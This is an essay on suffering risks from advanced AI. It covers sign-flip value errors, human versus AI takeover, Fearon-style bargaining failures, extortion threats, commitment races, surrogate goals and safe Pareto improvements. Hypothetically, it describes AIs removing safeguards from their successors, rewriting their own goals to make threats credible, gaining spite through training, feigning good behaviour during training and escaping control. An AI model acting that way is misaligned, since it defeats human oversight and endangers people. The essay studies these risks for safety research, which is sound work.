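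An AI that cares about everyone's happiness might accept suffering to save time. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. Sotala and Gloor point out that a classical utilitarian AI that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer rather than wait for a better design. A day spent on the design would count as a loss of almost 10^19 lives. The AI would count the robots' suffering too, but that suffering would outweigh even a short delay only if the number of robots were enormous.

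Other mistakes could come from learning human values too faithfully. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought preventing the "lascivious" dreams it might cause mattered more than preventing pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like that could enforce them for ever. Its makers might also tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, that would be about 8,000 people.

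In Tomasik's example of a near miss, designers want an AI to create vast numbers of happy simulated people. The AI leaves out some detail to save computing power, and the resulting minds are not quite human. They develop mental disorders or go mad in surroundings that don't suit them. A paperclip maximiser would be very unlikely to produce such people by accident, because nothing in its goal resembles them.

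He concludes that this danger may be greatest when research on AI safety has brought an AI's goals close to human values but can't yet keep people in control of it. Without any such research, the AI's goals would be nowhere near human ones, and with enough of it, people could notice and correct mistakes in its goals. Safety research could therefore increase the risk of near misses before reducing it, even while it lowers the risk from indifferent AI.

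A near miss in an AI's values is not always worse than indifference. An AI that slightly misunderstands happiness may still avoid burning people alive because they hate it, whereas a paperclip maximiser would avoid it only if that helped to make paperclips.

### The sign flip

The most extreme near miss requires only a single error. Suppose an AI is built to maximise V, a function that scores every possible future by human values. If a programming mistake, or a cosmic ray hitting a memory chip, puts a minus sign in front of V, the AI will try to bring about the worst possible future by those values.

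If a sign flip reversed the AI's goal, suffering would be close to what the AI was pursuing, so there could be vastly more of it than any indifferent AI would cause by accident. If there were a million times as much, even a one-in-a-million chance of a sign flip would roughly double the expected suffering.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Yudkowsky proposed keeping AI designs far away from any that could cause a "hyperexistential" outcome, meaning one worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He compares the problem to designing a calculator. A design that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that gives −34, and engineers simply try to prevent the error. That may be the best AI designers can do about human extinction, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a small change away from one that could destroy it.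 Fates worse than death are a much narrower target, because an AI would have to single out particular terrible states of the world, so designers might be able to stay well clear of them.

One apparent fix is to add a decoy. The AI maximises

U = V + W

where W says that the worst thing in the world, worse than anything V could describe, is a piece of paper with a certain long number written on it. If the sign flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. But Yudkowsky explains that the AI would probably remove the decoy. Nobody would ever write that number on paper unless W had given them a reason to, so the AI could best prevent it by leaving W out of its successor. A better decoy would be something harmless that happens occasionally anyway. W would then have to carry little enough weight that the AI didn't devote all its efforts to preventing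 it.

He preferred a deeper solution of never giving an early AI a full account of human values. It would get a limited task and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. People labelling examples for it would use the same label, "bad", for death and for everything worse than death. The AI would then lack the information to work out what people dread most, so a sign flip could not make it pursue those outcomes.

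Developers have instead trained today's models on human writing that describes in detail what people fear and how they have tortured each other. A model can know about torture without aiming for it, so Yudkowsky's principle could still apply to the goals that training rewards. The literal sign flip also looks less likely in a system whose aims are spread over a huge number of learned parameters, because there is no single V to negate. A sign error in the reward used for training is easier to imagine, but if training was gradual, the model would probably start behaving terribly while it was still weak enough for its makers to switch off. They would have much less time to notice in a hard takeoff.

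### A human ruler

People who keep control of AI avoid many of these errors, but they can be cruel themselves. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes four personality traits that make a powerful person especially dangerous: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without scruple), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Psychologists call these traits the Dark Tetrad, and people with one often have others.

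Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had several malevolent traits. When men who had plotted to kill Hitler were hanged, he had the hangings filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film again and again. People with such traits may also be more likely than average to gain power, since they often crave it and some of the traits help them win it. The most dangerous have enough self-control to hide these traits, so they rarely end up in the prisons where researchers study psychopaths.

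Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that extremist ideologies or political instability may explain the worst atrocities better than personality does. But they also note that some leaders in autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, adopted fairly beneficial policies, which suggests that personality matters where institutions don't restrain the ruler. A singleton would be the extreme case of such a system.

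A sadistic ruler with an AI workforce would need no human guards and could create new victims at will. Such a ruler could also cause suffering by accident. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to take more risks and ignore warning signs, so one of them might build an AI that escapes control.

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a self-described rough research note, compares a human who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. Davidson expects AI systems to behave better than people on average, because evolution favored humans who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward AI for being kind and honest and can monitor it constantly.

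But neither a human nor an AI that takes over the world is likely to be average. Suppose 1 per cent of people are severely sadistic and each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to seize power. The chance that a usurper is severely sadistic would then be about 9 per cent. If an AI takes over, its training has also failed in some way. Davidson thinks the failure is most likely to be in the part that teaches it to accept human control. Its other values might still be fairly good, though he is far less sure about the values of future AI than about those of people.

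He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because humans are more likely to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. But he notes that rulers often hurt people to get or keep power, and a ruler whose power was secure would have less need to. He also expects future AI to be trained mostly on automated tasks, which reward productivity more than kindness. An AI trained this way might fill space with things of no value to people.

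That last possibility is less of a disaster for someone focused on suffering than it is for Davidson. A galaxy of pointless, unconscious machinery would be an enormous waste, but nothing in it would suffer. His note gives good reasons to fear deliberate cruelty more from a human ruler than from an AI. It is much less help in judging which would cause more suffering as a by-product, because he doesn't estimate how many workers or simulated minds each would create.

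A commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that people often discussed the question at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and that various people who considered it thought a human takeover was probably better in expectation than an AI takeover.

### When nobody can change course

Many tyrannies have ended when the tyrant died. Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had commanded an obedient superintelligence and could have lived forever by copying his mind onto a computer. With no foreign enemies and no successor, nobody would be left to restrain him. An AI ruler doesn't age, so it wouldn't need to be copied. Tomasik adds that a digital singleton would probably consider the consequences of its actions much more carefully than humanity does, so it would be unlikely to destroy itself by accident.

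Lock-in doesn't by itself make a cruel ruler more likely. Suppose each new ruler has a 9 per cent chance of being a sadist. If the world chose a new ruler every 30 years, sadists would rule about 9 per cent of the time. If it chose once and for ever, there would be a 9 per cent chance of permanent sadistic rule, so the expected share of time under sadists would be the same. But lock-in removes the chance to reduce that share. People who can replace their rulers can learn from a bad one and find ways to keep another out of power.

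Permanence also makes a humane singleton attractive, because such an agent would protect weaker minds for as long as it lasted. But even a kind ruler could lock in a mistake. If a well-meaning Victorian had made the moral opinions of the day permanent, women might still give birth without anaesthetic.

### Putting invented numbers on the comparison

Tomasik tried to add up the suffering that an uncontrolled AI and a human-inspired one might each cause. He made up the numbers, in arbitrary units, and said the analysis had "huge error bars". Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented.

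| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | Not listed |
| Wild nature that people preserve | Not listed | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | Not listed | −3 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | Not listed | −100 |
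| Sadists with computing power | Not listed | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to create more universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | Not listed | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

Human empathy makes the experiments less painful in the right-hand column. It could make the subroutines less painful too, but satisfying human values is more complicated than making paperclips and may take more sentient helpers, so Tomasik gives a slightly worse figure for subroutines. The −100 for simulations covers suffering such as that of conscious monsters in violent games, or of insects eaten by spiders on the ceiling of a simulated party. He didn't expect most such simulations to involve intense suffering, but there might be an enormous number of them.

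The uncontrolled AI scores 18.2 points better, but a modest change to almost any of the larger items would reverse that. If the simulations that people value subtract 80 points instead of 100, the human-inspired AI's total becomes −208.2, which is 1.8 points better than the uncontrolled AI's. Raising the benefit from unforeseen discoveries from 50 to 70 has the same effect. So does making the uncontrolled AI's experiments a quarter worse, which lowers its total to −230. Tomasik writes later in the essay that a first-guess calculation may favour human-inspired AI, although the numbers he lists favour the uncontrolled AI.

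The uncontrolled total could be less negative, because the −100 for creating more universe assumes that the AI wants as much of something as possible. An AI that wants as little as possible of something, such as cancer, might prefer a smaller universe. Tomasik suggests +50 for that case, which would bring the total to −60. He guesses that such "minimisers" are less common than maximisers. If a quarter of uncontrolled AIs were minimisers, the average total would be −172.5.

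The list is more useful for showing where the disagreement lies. Without the three items that depend on unforeseen discoveries, the totals are −110 for uncontrolled AI and −208.2 for human-inspired AI. Nearly all of that gap corresponds to the 100 points for simulations that people value. Anyone who expects people to create simulated worlds freely has reason to fear human control, but a reader who thinks humane governments would ban conscious monsters in games should favour it much more than these totals suggest.

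The totals can't show how likely either ranking is to be right. The numbers don't come from data, and several could be wrong by a factor of ten. The list also has no entry for near misses, which Tomasik discusses separately, or for threats from rival AIs. And its second column groups a careful democracy with a sadistic dictator, though the two would produce very different futures.

In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik gives a 52 per cent probability that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. He warns that most of the numbers there are quick, intuitive guesses. He also gives a 72 per cent probability that human-inspired settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevents, so he is comparing two futures that he mostly expects to be bad.

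A 52 per cent credence that human control would reduce suffering is close to even odds, and it leaves out how much suffering human control might prevent or add. If human control had a 52 per cent chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 48 per cent chance of adding 100, it would add about 43 units on average, even though it would be more likely to help than to harm.

Tomasik's friend Stafforini independently answered a similar question in *My beliefs* and gave 5 per cent. An earlier version of Tomasik's list had 65 per cent for the same question, which asked what each would believe after ten more years of thought. Stafforini expected uncontrolled AI to create no suffering, because he doubted that its processes would be conscious, while he expected people to create some suffering along with much more happiness. He kept the figure at 5 per cent in *My beliefs, updated* and called his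 confidence in it "highish". The two men therefore disagree mainly about which minds can suffer, and better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle that.

### Failing safely

People who disagree about which ruler would be worse can still try to make any failure less terrible. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) argues that avoiding a limited set of outcomes is easier than achieving one specific outcome. An AI might need to get thousands of details right to build a good future, but far fewer to avoid building a hell.

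Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a fallback goal. If its main goal, which might be to serve human values in full, failed safety tests, the AI would switch to a simpler and less ambitious one, such as buying time for people to solve the problem properly. The designers would have to choose tests that people with different values could accept, and make sure the AI switched when it should. Ensuring the switch looks especially hard, because whatever corrupted the main goal might also corrupt the tests or the switching mechanism.

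Tomasik considers designs, such as minimisers, that might cause less suffering even if people lost control completely. On his invented numbers, replacing a maximiser with a minimiser improves the outcome by 150 points, about eight times the gap between uncontrolled and human-inspired AI. An AI with simple goals might also need fewer sentient helpers than one with complicated goals.

It is harder to judge how much suffering an AI with modest goals would cause. An AI that wants only one paperclip on each planet would have a lot of resources left over, and it might spend them on endless research to make sure the paperclips were there. A paperclip maximiser would put more of its resources into paperclips and might run fewer minds. But the modest AI would be easier to bargain with and would have no reason to create new universes. Tomasik also imagines an AI instructed to stop once it is 70 per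 cent sure that it has made one paperclip, and then to abandon any plans for space. This AI might cause little suffering, depending on how scrupulously it checked.

Keeping an AI out of space altogether would limit the damage most, but he thinks anyone able to impose that limit on a superintelligence could probably have controlled it in the first place. Many AI scientists might not want the limit either. He guesses that if an AI had killed everyone, most of them would rather it at least spread life and complexity through the universe.

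A more serious flaw in a fallback goal of reducing suffering is that other superintelligences, if they exist, could coerce the AI by creating suffering or threatening to. The goal would be safest for a singleton, which has no such rivals unless it meets aliens. But designers would have to choose the goal before they knew whether their AI would end up alone.

A narrower rule could reduce the danger. An AI that refuses to cause suffering itself, but has no goal of reducing it elsewhere, gives an extortionist less leverage, though it would also do nothing to help another AI's victims. Yudkowsky's limited AI also offers some protection, because it has no representation of what people consider worse than death, so a rival would find it harder to use such a fate as a threat against it.

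## Suffering from conflict and threats between factions

Factions that share power could fight each other, which can't happen under a sole ruler. All of them would lose something in a war, so intelligent factions would have reason to negotiate instead. Political scientists have long asked why states in the same position often go to war anyway, and researchers on suffering risks have applied the answers to AI.

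### Why a fight can start when a better deal exists

The standard account comes from the political scientist Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things the two sides could have kept, so there is nearly always a settlement both would prefer.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A war would cost each side 10, and A would win with probability 0.6. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than a war. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of winning is p, and the costs of war are c_A and c_B, A's share can lie anywhere between

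p − c_A and p + c_B

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined expected losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. This gives some reason for optimism about superintelligent factions, whose wars could be extremely destructive. The result assumes that neither side likes gambling or enjoys fighting for its own sake.

Fearon's first explanation is that private information could stop rational leaders from finding a deal in this range. If B believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3, B expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war and won't accept less. A still wants at least 50. Together they demand 110 out of 100, so no deal can satisfy both.

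If two fully rational sides disagree about the odds, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could talk, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can rely on what the other says. Revealing the truth can also be dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. They had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained its plan for winning, the plan would have been less likely to work.

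Enforceable contracts would only partly solve this problem. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. Even with perfect enforcement, a side's best strategy may include a calculated risk of war.

Fearon's other main answer is that the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the prize yields 10 a year for ten years, and A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 this year but will be 0.8 from next year on. B can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting now. If B waits, A can offer it at most this year's 10. Next year B could expect only 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8 from a war over what remains, so A would have no reason to give it more than that. B would therefore get at most 18 by waiting, so it attacks now. Both would do better if A gave B 70 of the 100, but A can't commit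 now to giving B that much once A is stronger.

In this example, B is afraid of the peace terms it will have to accept later, not of an attack by A. A state falling behind in an AI race could be in the same position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems of this kind contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

An advantage to striking first creates another commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With the single prize of 100, suppose A wins 75 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 45 per cent if B does. After the costs of fighting, A can expect 65 from attacking first and B can expect 45. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 satisfies both, although a shared police force could make an even split hold. Fearon doubted that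 many wars start from such an extreme case. He thought first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of workable deals, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

The sides might also fight because they want something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon found this explanation less convincing, because they can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) goes further and treats indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, because a lottery would avoid a war if the loser could be relied on to accept the result. Sole control of a superintelligence looks like an indivisible prize, but two factions could in principle agree to build one that gives each side's values a fixed weight.

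### How a threat could cause extreme suffering

Suffering is a by-product of most wars, but some threats use it deliberately as leverage, which is why people who study s-risks worry about them so much. A faction might tell a rival, "Give us this galaxy, or we will create a trillion minds in agony." The faction may not want to create these minds, and it won't if the rival gives in. If the rival refuses, the faction might still create them, either to make its next threat believable or because it has bound itself to do so.

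Let D be the value of what the threatener demands, H the harm the target would suffer by its own values, and q the chance that the threatener means it. A target that looks only at the case in front of it gives in if

q × H > D

For a target that doesn't care about suffering in other minds, H is zero and the threat is useless. For one that cares a great deal, H might be 1,000 when D is 10, and a 1 per cent chance that the threat is real would be enough to make it hesitate. Caring about suffering therefore makes a target easier to exploit. Threatening such a target may also take few resources, since simulating tormented minds could require far less than conquering territory. A faction that wanted only territory would be harder to threaten, because a rival would have to seize or destroy some of it.

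The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) suspects that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* makes the related claim that several kinds of deliberately caused suffering are among the largest s-risks in expectation. Nobody has ever observed a threat of this kind, so neither claim is based on frequency data. The argument for both is that a threatener looks for whatever its target hates most, while an indifferent AI causes suffering only where that happens to be useful.

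One reviewer of the Center's plans accepted that conflict and threats were the most plausible route to widespread, deliberate suffering, because an amoral AI would otherwise have little reason to want people to suffer rather than not exist. But the reviewer thought that people who don't put preventing suffering far above everything else should work on other safety problems, since an AI that doesn't care about humans seemed more likely and easier to prevent.

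In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) treats threats as an obstacle to very good futures. In one of the collection's essays, he and Fin Moorhouse hope that groups with different values could gain a lot by trading with each other, but they see threats as a problem for this hope. Their assessment depends partly on how much weight bad things get relative to good ones. MacAskill's own draft estimate is that suffering should count between four and ten times as much as happiness.

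Suppose factions spent a tenth of all resources on carrying out threats and the rest on creating happiness, and a unit of resources produced as much suffering in the first use as happiness in the second. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, it would cancel 44 per cent of the good. If it counts ten times as much, the future would be slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill nevertheless suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks. He expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce predictably.

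### What AI would change

Jesse Clifton wrote the Center's first research agenda on these questions, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. It asks how power will be distributed when transformative AI arrives, what would make an AI's promises and threats believable, and which ways of bargaining avoid destructive fights. It also proposes experiments with existing AI systems, studies of how people behave when AI bargains for them, and theoretical work on rational choice.

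AI systems might be better able than human negotiators to show that they are telling the truth. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that an AI could copy itself and let a rival inspect the copy until the rival understood the original's commitments. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, an arrangement known as a "value handshake".

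Software can make its promises conditional too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray, an AI could adopt the rule "I cooperate if and only if you have adopted this same rule." Two AIs with this rule can cooperate safely. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to AIs that reveal private information only if the other side has made suitable commitments, and proves that this can lead to efficient outcomes under certain conditions. For example, a faction could reveal how strong it is once its rival had committed not to exploit that information.

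In principle, then, AI could solve both of Fearon's main problems. Clifton gives three reasons why it might not:

- Building a more transparent successor might take time, and a faction that stopped to do it could fall behind its rivals.
- Early AI systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves or understand a rival's inner workings.
- Some facts may be too complicated to disclose. To learn how willing a huge AI civilisation was to fight, a rival might have to run expensive simulations of it.

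The inspector also has to know that the copy is the program the faction runs, since a faction could hand over a peaceful-looking one and run another. Checking this would probably require monitoring the faction's hardware.

Partial progress could make matters worse, because an AI that can commit itself more credibly can also make more credible threats, and so may make them more often. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible. If so, a faction could sign one that obliges it to punish anyone who refuses its demands. Human legal systems generally don't let extortionists bind themselves this way, for example by asking a court to jail them if they fail to carry out a threat.

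An AI might change its own goals to bargain better. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that doing so could make an AI better at promising, threatening or resisting blackmail, provided others could see at least part of its goals. (The orthogonality thesis is the view that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) For example, an AI that came to value revenge for its own sake would no longer need a reputation to make its threats believable.

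Training could produce such tastes without anybody choosing them. If developers keep whichever AI scores highest relative to its opponents, an AI that gives up one point to make an opponent lose three improves its relative score by two, so the training rewards spite. Clifton thinks pure spite, meaning a wish to hurt a rival regardless of the harm to oneself, is unlikely. But even mild spite narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to a fight, because each gets some satisfaction from the other's losses. In the first example above, if each side gained half a point of satisfaction for every point the other lost in a war, its net loss from war would be 5 points instead of 10, and the range would shrink from 20 points to 10.

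### Commitments made too early

Even if AI factions were perfectly honest and could make unbreakable promises, they could still face a *commitment race*, in which each hurries to bind itself to a tough demand before its rival does. This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

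DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that the demands are incompatible.

They needn't be stupid to do this. Suppose two flexible AIs would get 50 each, a committed AI would get 60 against a flexible one's 40, and two committed AIs would fight and end up with 10 each. If q is the chance that the other side commits, committing is the better choice when

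60(1 − q) + 10q > 50(1 − q) + 40q

which is true whenever q is below 25 per cent. Two AIs that each put the chance at 20 per cent would both commit, and both would be left with 10.

To avoid conflict, an AI could promise to drop its demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni points out that a rival who knew about this promise would have an incentive to make a high demand. Each AI might therefore keep its commitment unconditional.

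Speed makes the problem worse if AI systems can make commitments faster than they can check each other's, but it would help if checking sped up more. Transparency also has mixed effects. Close monitoring could reveal that a rival is about to build a doomsday device, but it also gives factions more reason to make dangerous commitments, because a commitment puts little pressure on rivals who can't see it.

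### Refusing to give in

The simplest defence against threats is never to reward them. A threatener that expects a refusal gains nothing by making the threat, since carrying it out only costs resources. To see how firm a target must be, suppose a successful threat gains 10, carrying out a failed one costs 1, and the threatener has bound itself to carry out any threat that fails. If s is the chance that the target gives in, the threat is worth making when

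s × 10 > (1 − s) × 1

or whenever s is above about 9 per cent.

| Chance that the target gives in | Average gain from a threat | Is the threat worth making? | Threats carried out, per 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | No | 0 |
| 5% | −0.45 | No | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | Yes | 90 |
| 50% | 4.5 | Yes | 50 |
| 99% | 9.89 | Yes | 1 |

Threats cause the most suffering when the target is almost firm enough to deter them. A target that would give in 5 per cent of the time faces no threats, but one that would give in 10 per cent of the time faces all of them, and the threatener carries out nine in ten. If the target nearly always gives in, little suffering results in the short run, but the target loses whatever its rivals demand and gives them a reason to demand more.

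Refusal therefore works only if it is close to certain and the threatener knows it. A rival might still carry out its threat if it misjudged the target or committed to the threat before learning of the target's policy. Extortion can also be hard to tell from hard bargaining. A faction that refuses every demand backed by the possibility of war might reject a reasonable settlement and cause the conflict it wanted to avoid.

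### Giving a threatener something harmless to threaten

A *surrogate goal* is meant to limit the damage when refusal fails. An AI adopts an extra goal that nobody would otherwise care about, such as avoiding being shot with a water pistol, and treats threats against that goal as seriously as threats against what it really values. A rival can then threaten it with a water pistol and get the same response as if it had threatened torture. If negotiations break down and the rival carries out its threat, it fires a water pistol instead of torturing anyone.

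According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea, his harmless decoy against a sign flip.

The rival has to prefer the harmless threat, so it must be slightly easier to carry out and no less effective. If the rival doubts that the AI minds water pistols, the AI may have to respond more readily to surrogate threats to compensate. The AI still gives in to extortion as often as before, but its refusals lead to less harm. In the third row of the table, the 90 threats that a rival carries out would be soakings instead of atrocities.

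A surrogate goal would not stop a sadist, who wants the suffering itself. It also fails if the threatener thinks it is a bluff. The order of decisions matters too, because an AI that makes aggressive demands before adopting a surrogate goal would have set those demands for reasons its rivals might not accept. DiGiovanni's agenda discusses the possibility that surrogate goals work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

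### Replacing a real war with a simulated one

Surrogate goals are one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how factions bargain that leaves every side at least as well off, however each would otherwise have bargained. The factions don't need to agree on what is fair, a question they might otherwise have gone to war over.

One version is a simulated war. The sides bargain as hard as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they run a simulation they both trust and accept its result. In the first example in this section, A could expect 60 from a simulated war instead of 50 from a real one, and B could expect 40 instead of 30. A simulated war can help even if the sides disagree about the odds. If B believes A has only a 0.3 chance of winning, no division satisfies both, but A expects 60 from the simulation and B expects 70. Both prefer it to a real war, as long as each thinks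 the simulator will get the odds right and the loser has to accept the result.

In a more extreme example from DiGiovanni, two AIs are negotiating over whose values to build into a successor. One insists on a 50 per cent share, while the other insists on 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Because neither will give way, these policies lead to the destruction of everything. But each AI could add a clause to its policy that applies only if the other has one as well. Under these clauses, they would make the same demands as before, but if they still disagreed, both would try to take over without using doomsday devices, which would be a much less terrible conflict.

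It is less clear that both sides would agree to the arrangement. An AI that expects a failed negotiation to end in a harmless simulation may demand more, perhaps 60 per cent instead of 50, much as an insured driver may take more risks. Its rival would have good reason to refuse the arrangement unless it could verify that the demands hadn't changed. The two might also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and his colleagues have found conditions under which rational AIs would agree, but their results assume that the sides commit at the same time, can verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, and hold certain beliefs about rivals who opt out.

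Developers could rule out these solutions by accident. A company might sensibly forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. The exception would have to be very narrow, because an uncontrolled AI could use a broader one as an excuse to rewrite its values.

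### When research on AI conflict would help

DiGiovanni thinks AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements even without further work on them, but not with overwhelming probability, and that the stakes are high enough to make a small increase in that probability worth working for. An AI that could invent a better way of bargaining would still be unable to use it if the AI or its developers had already made the wrong commitment.

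Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni examined the question more broadly in a series of essays for the Center. They argue that technical work on conflict can make a difference because an AI that does what its overseers intend isn't guaranteed to bargain well without it. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* describes overseers who lock in a design that can't disclose information or keep promises, and an AI that unintentionally corrupts the preferences of the people it serves. A catastrophe could also leave nobody able to correct an AI that had misunderstood what its overseers wanted. They consider research on how AI should bargain among the most promising, because it could help keep well-meaning systems from locking in disastrous decisions.

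The essays also consider AI that its makers can't control. They suggest that even crude changes to training could make such an AI less spiteful or less fond of risk, if made before it learned to behave well merely to get through training. This would be valuable for reducing suffering because it might limit the damage if the main effort to control AI fails. The idea is speculative, since developers would have to influence an AI's attitude to conflict without being able to give it the goals they wanted.

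Some of this can be tested on current models. The Center on Long-Term Risk published its new agenda in April 2026, and its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial work on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) explains how to develop the tests and what should count as a clear failure. The plan is to begin with conversations, move to negotiations in which AI agents delegate to other agents, and then use richer simulated environments. Testers would look for models that recommend an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, or that refuse a safe improvement because they have misunderstood the other side's incentives.

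In April, DiGiovanni's impression was that models mostly reasoned poorly about these ideas, even with plenty of background material. That judgement was anecdotal, and developers have since built better models. He also expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he isn't sure how well results from current models will apply to future ones. Bad advice from a model in a conversation is evidence of what an early AI negotiator might do, but much weaker evidence about an AI that can inspect its rivals and redesign itself.

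Very few people are working on the problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* estimates that the equivalent of about 2.5 people work full-time on safe Pareto improvements.

### Would a hard takeoff avoid all this?

A singleton would have no rivals on Earth to threaten it, but factions could still fight before one exists, and a hard takeoff makes one of Fearon's problems worse. In the ten-year example, B attacked because A's chance of winning was about to jump from 0.3 to 0.8. If that chance had risen by only three percentage points a year, A could have kept the peace by giving B most of each year's 10, starting with 9.7 in the first year. A sudden jump is too large to compensate for in this way. States that expected a rival's AI to leap ahead within months would have a stronger reason to attack the rival's data centres beforehand, and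 less time to negotiate.

The factions in such a race would probably also be bad at making peace. They would be hiding their progress, and their AI might be good at cyberattacks long before it could design a trustworthy treaty. The winner would gain permanent control of everything, so a faction that expected to lose would see almost any risk as worth taking.

A war during the race would use only one planet's resources, so although it could kill billions of people, it would not by itself create more suffering than all of Earth's history. A threat could create that much suffering only if someone locked it into a system that later spread into space. For example, a faction might commit its AI to punishing everyone who opposed it during the race, then win and be unable or unwilling to undo the commitment.

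In a lasting multipolar world, factions could still be threatening each other once they have settled other stars and can create suffering on an astronomical scale. A hard takeoff that ends in a singleton avoids most of that danger but makes the race more unstable. A soft takeoff doesn't remove the danger, but it gives factions more time to learn how to inspect each other and make safe agreements. How much that time helps depends on whether they learn this before one of them makes an irreversible commitment.

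## Suffering from competition and from what factions permit

Factions that never go to war could still cause enormous suffering. If minds that suffer are better workers, competition will favour the factions that use them. And if many people or AIs own large amounts of computing power, some may allow cruelty that others would forbid.

### If anxious workers get more done

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an economy in which most minds are *brain emulations*, software copies of human brains, and work constantly. Sotala and Gloor quote a passage in which the reader is running up a steep treadmill, gasping for air. A timer shows that the next break is more than 49 years away. That break will be the reader's death, and the reader wishes they "had not been born."

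Bostrom doesn't think such suffering is inevitable, but he argues that nobody can be sure happy minds would be the most productive under all conditions. If anxious minds did more work with the same computing power, a company could run a million copies of its best anxious worker even if nobody there wanted to hurt them.

Small differences in output compound. Suppose two factions start with equal wealth and reinvest everything they produce. One has contented workers and doubles its wealth every year. The other has miserable workers who produce 10 per cent more, so its wealth grows by 110 per cent a year. After ten years the kinder faction has 38 per cent of their combined wealth, and after 50 years it has 8 per cent.

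The kinder faction could keep up if its rival spent about 9 per cent of its output on luxuries. If laws or strong defences protected what it already owned, it could also fall behind and still treat its own workers well. Competitive pressure is greatest while factions are racing to claim resources, or when a larger economy can take over a smaller one.

Hanson was more hopeful in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a world run by emulations. He expected them to spend most of their time working and still be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor object that he gives no reason to expect a happy future if economic pressure doesn't happen to favour well-being. Who is right therefore depends on whether the cheapest minds that can do the job suffer. If they don't, the faction with miserable workers is the one that shrinks to 8 per cent.

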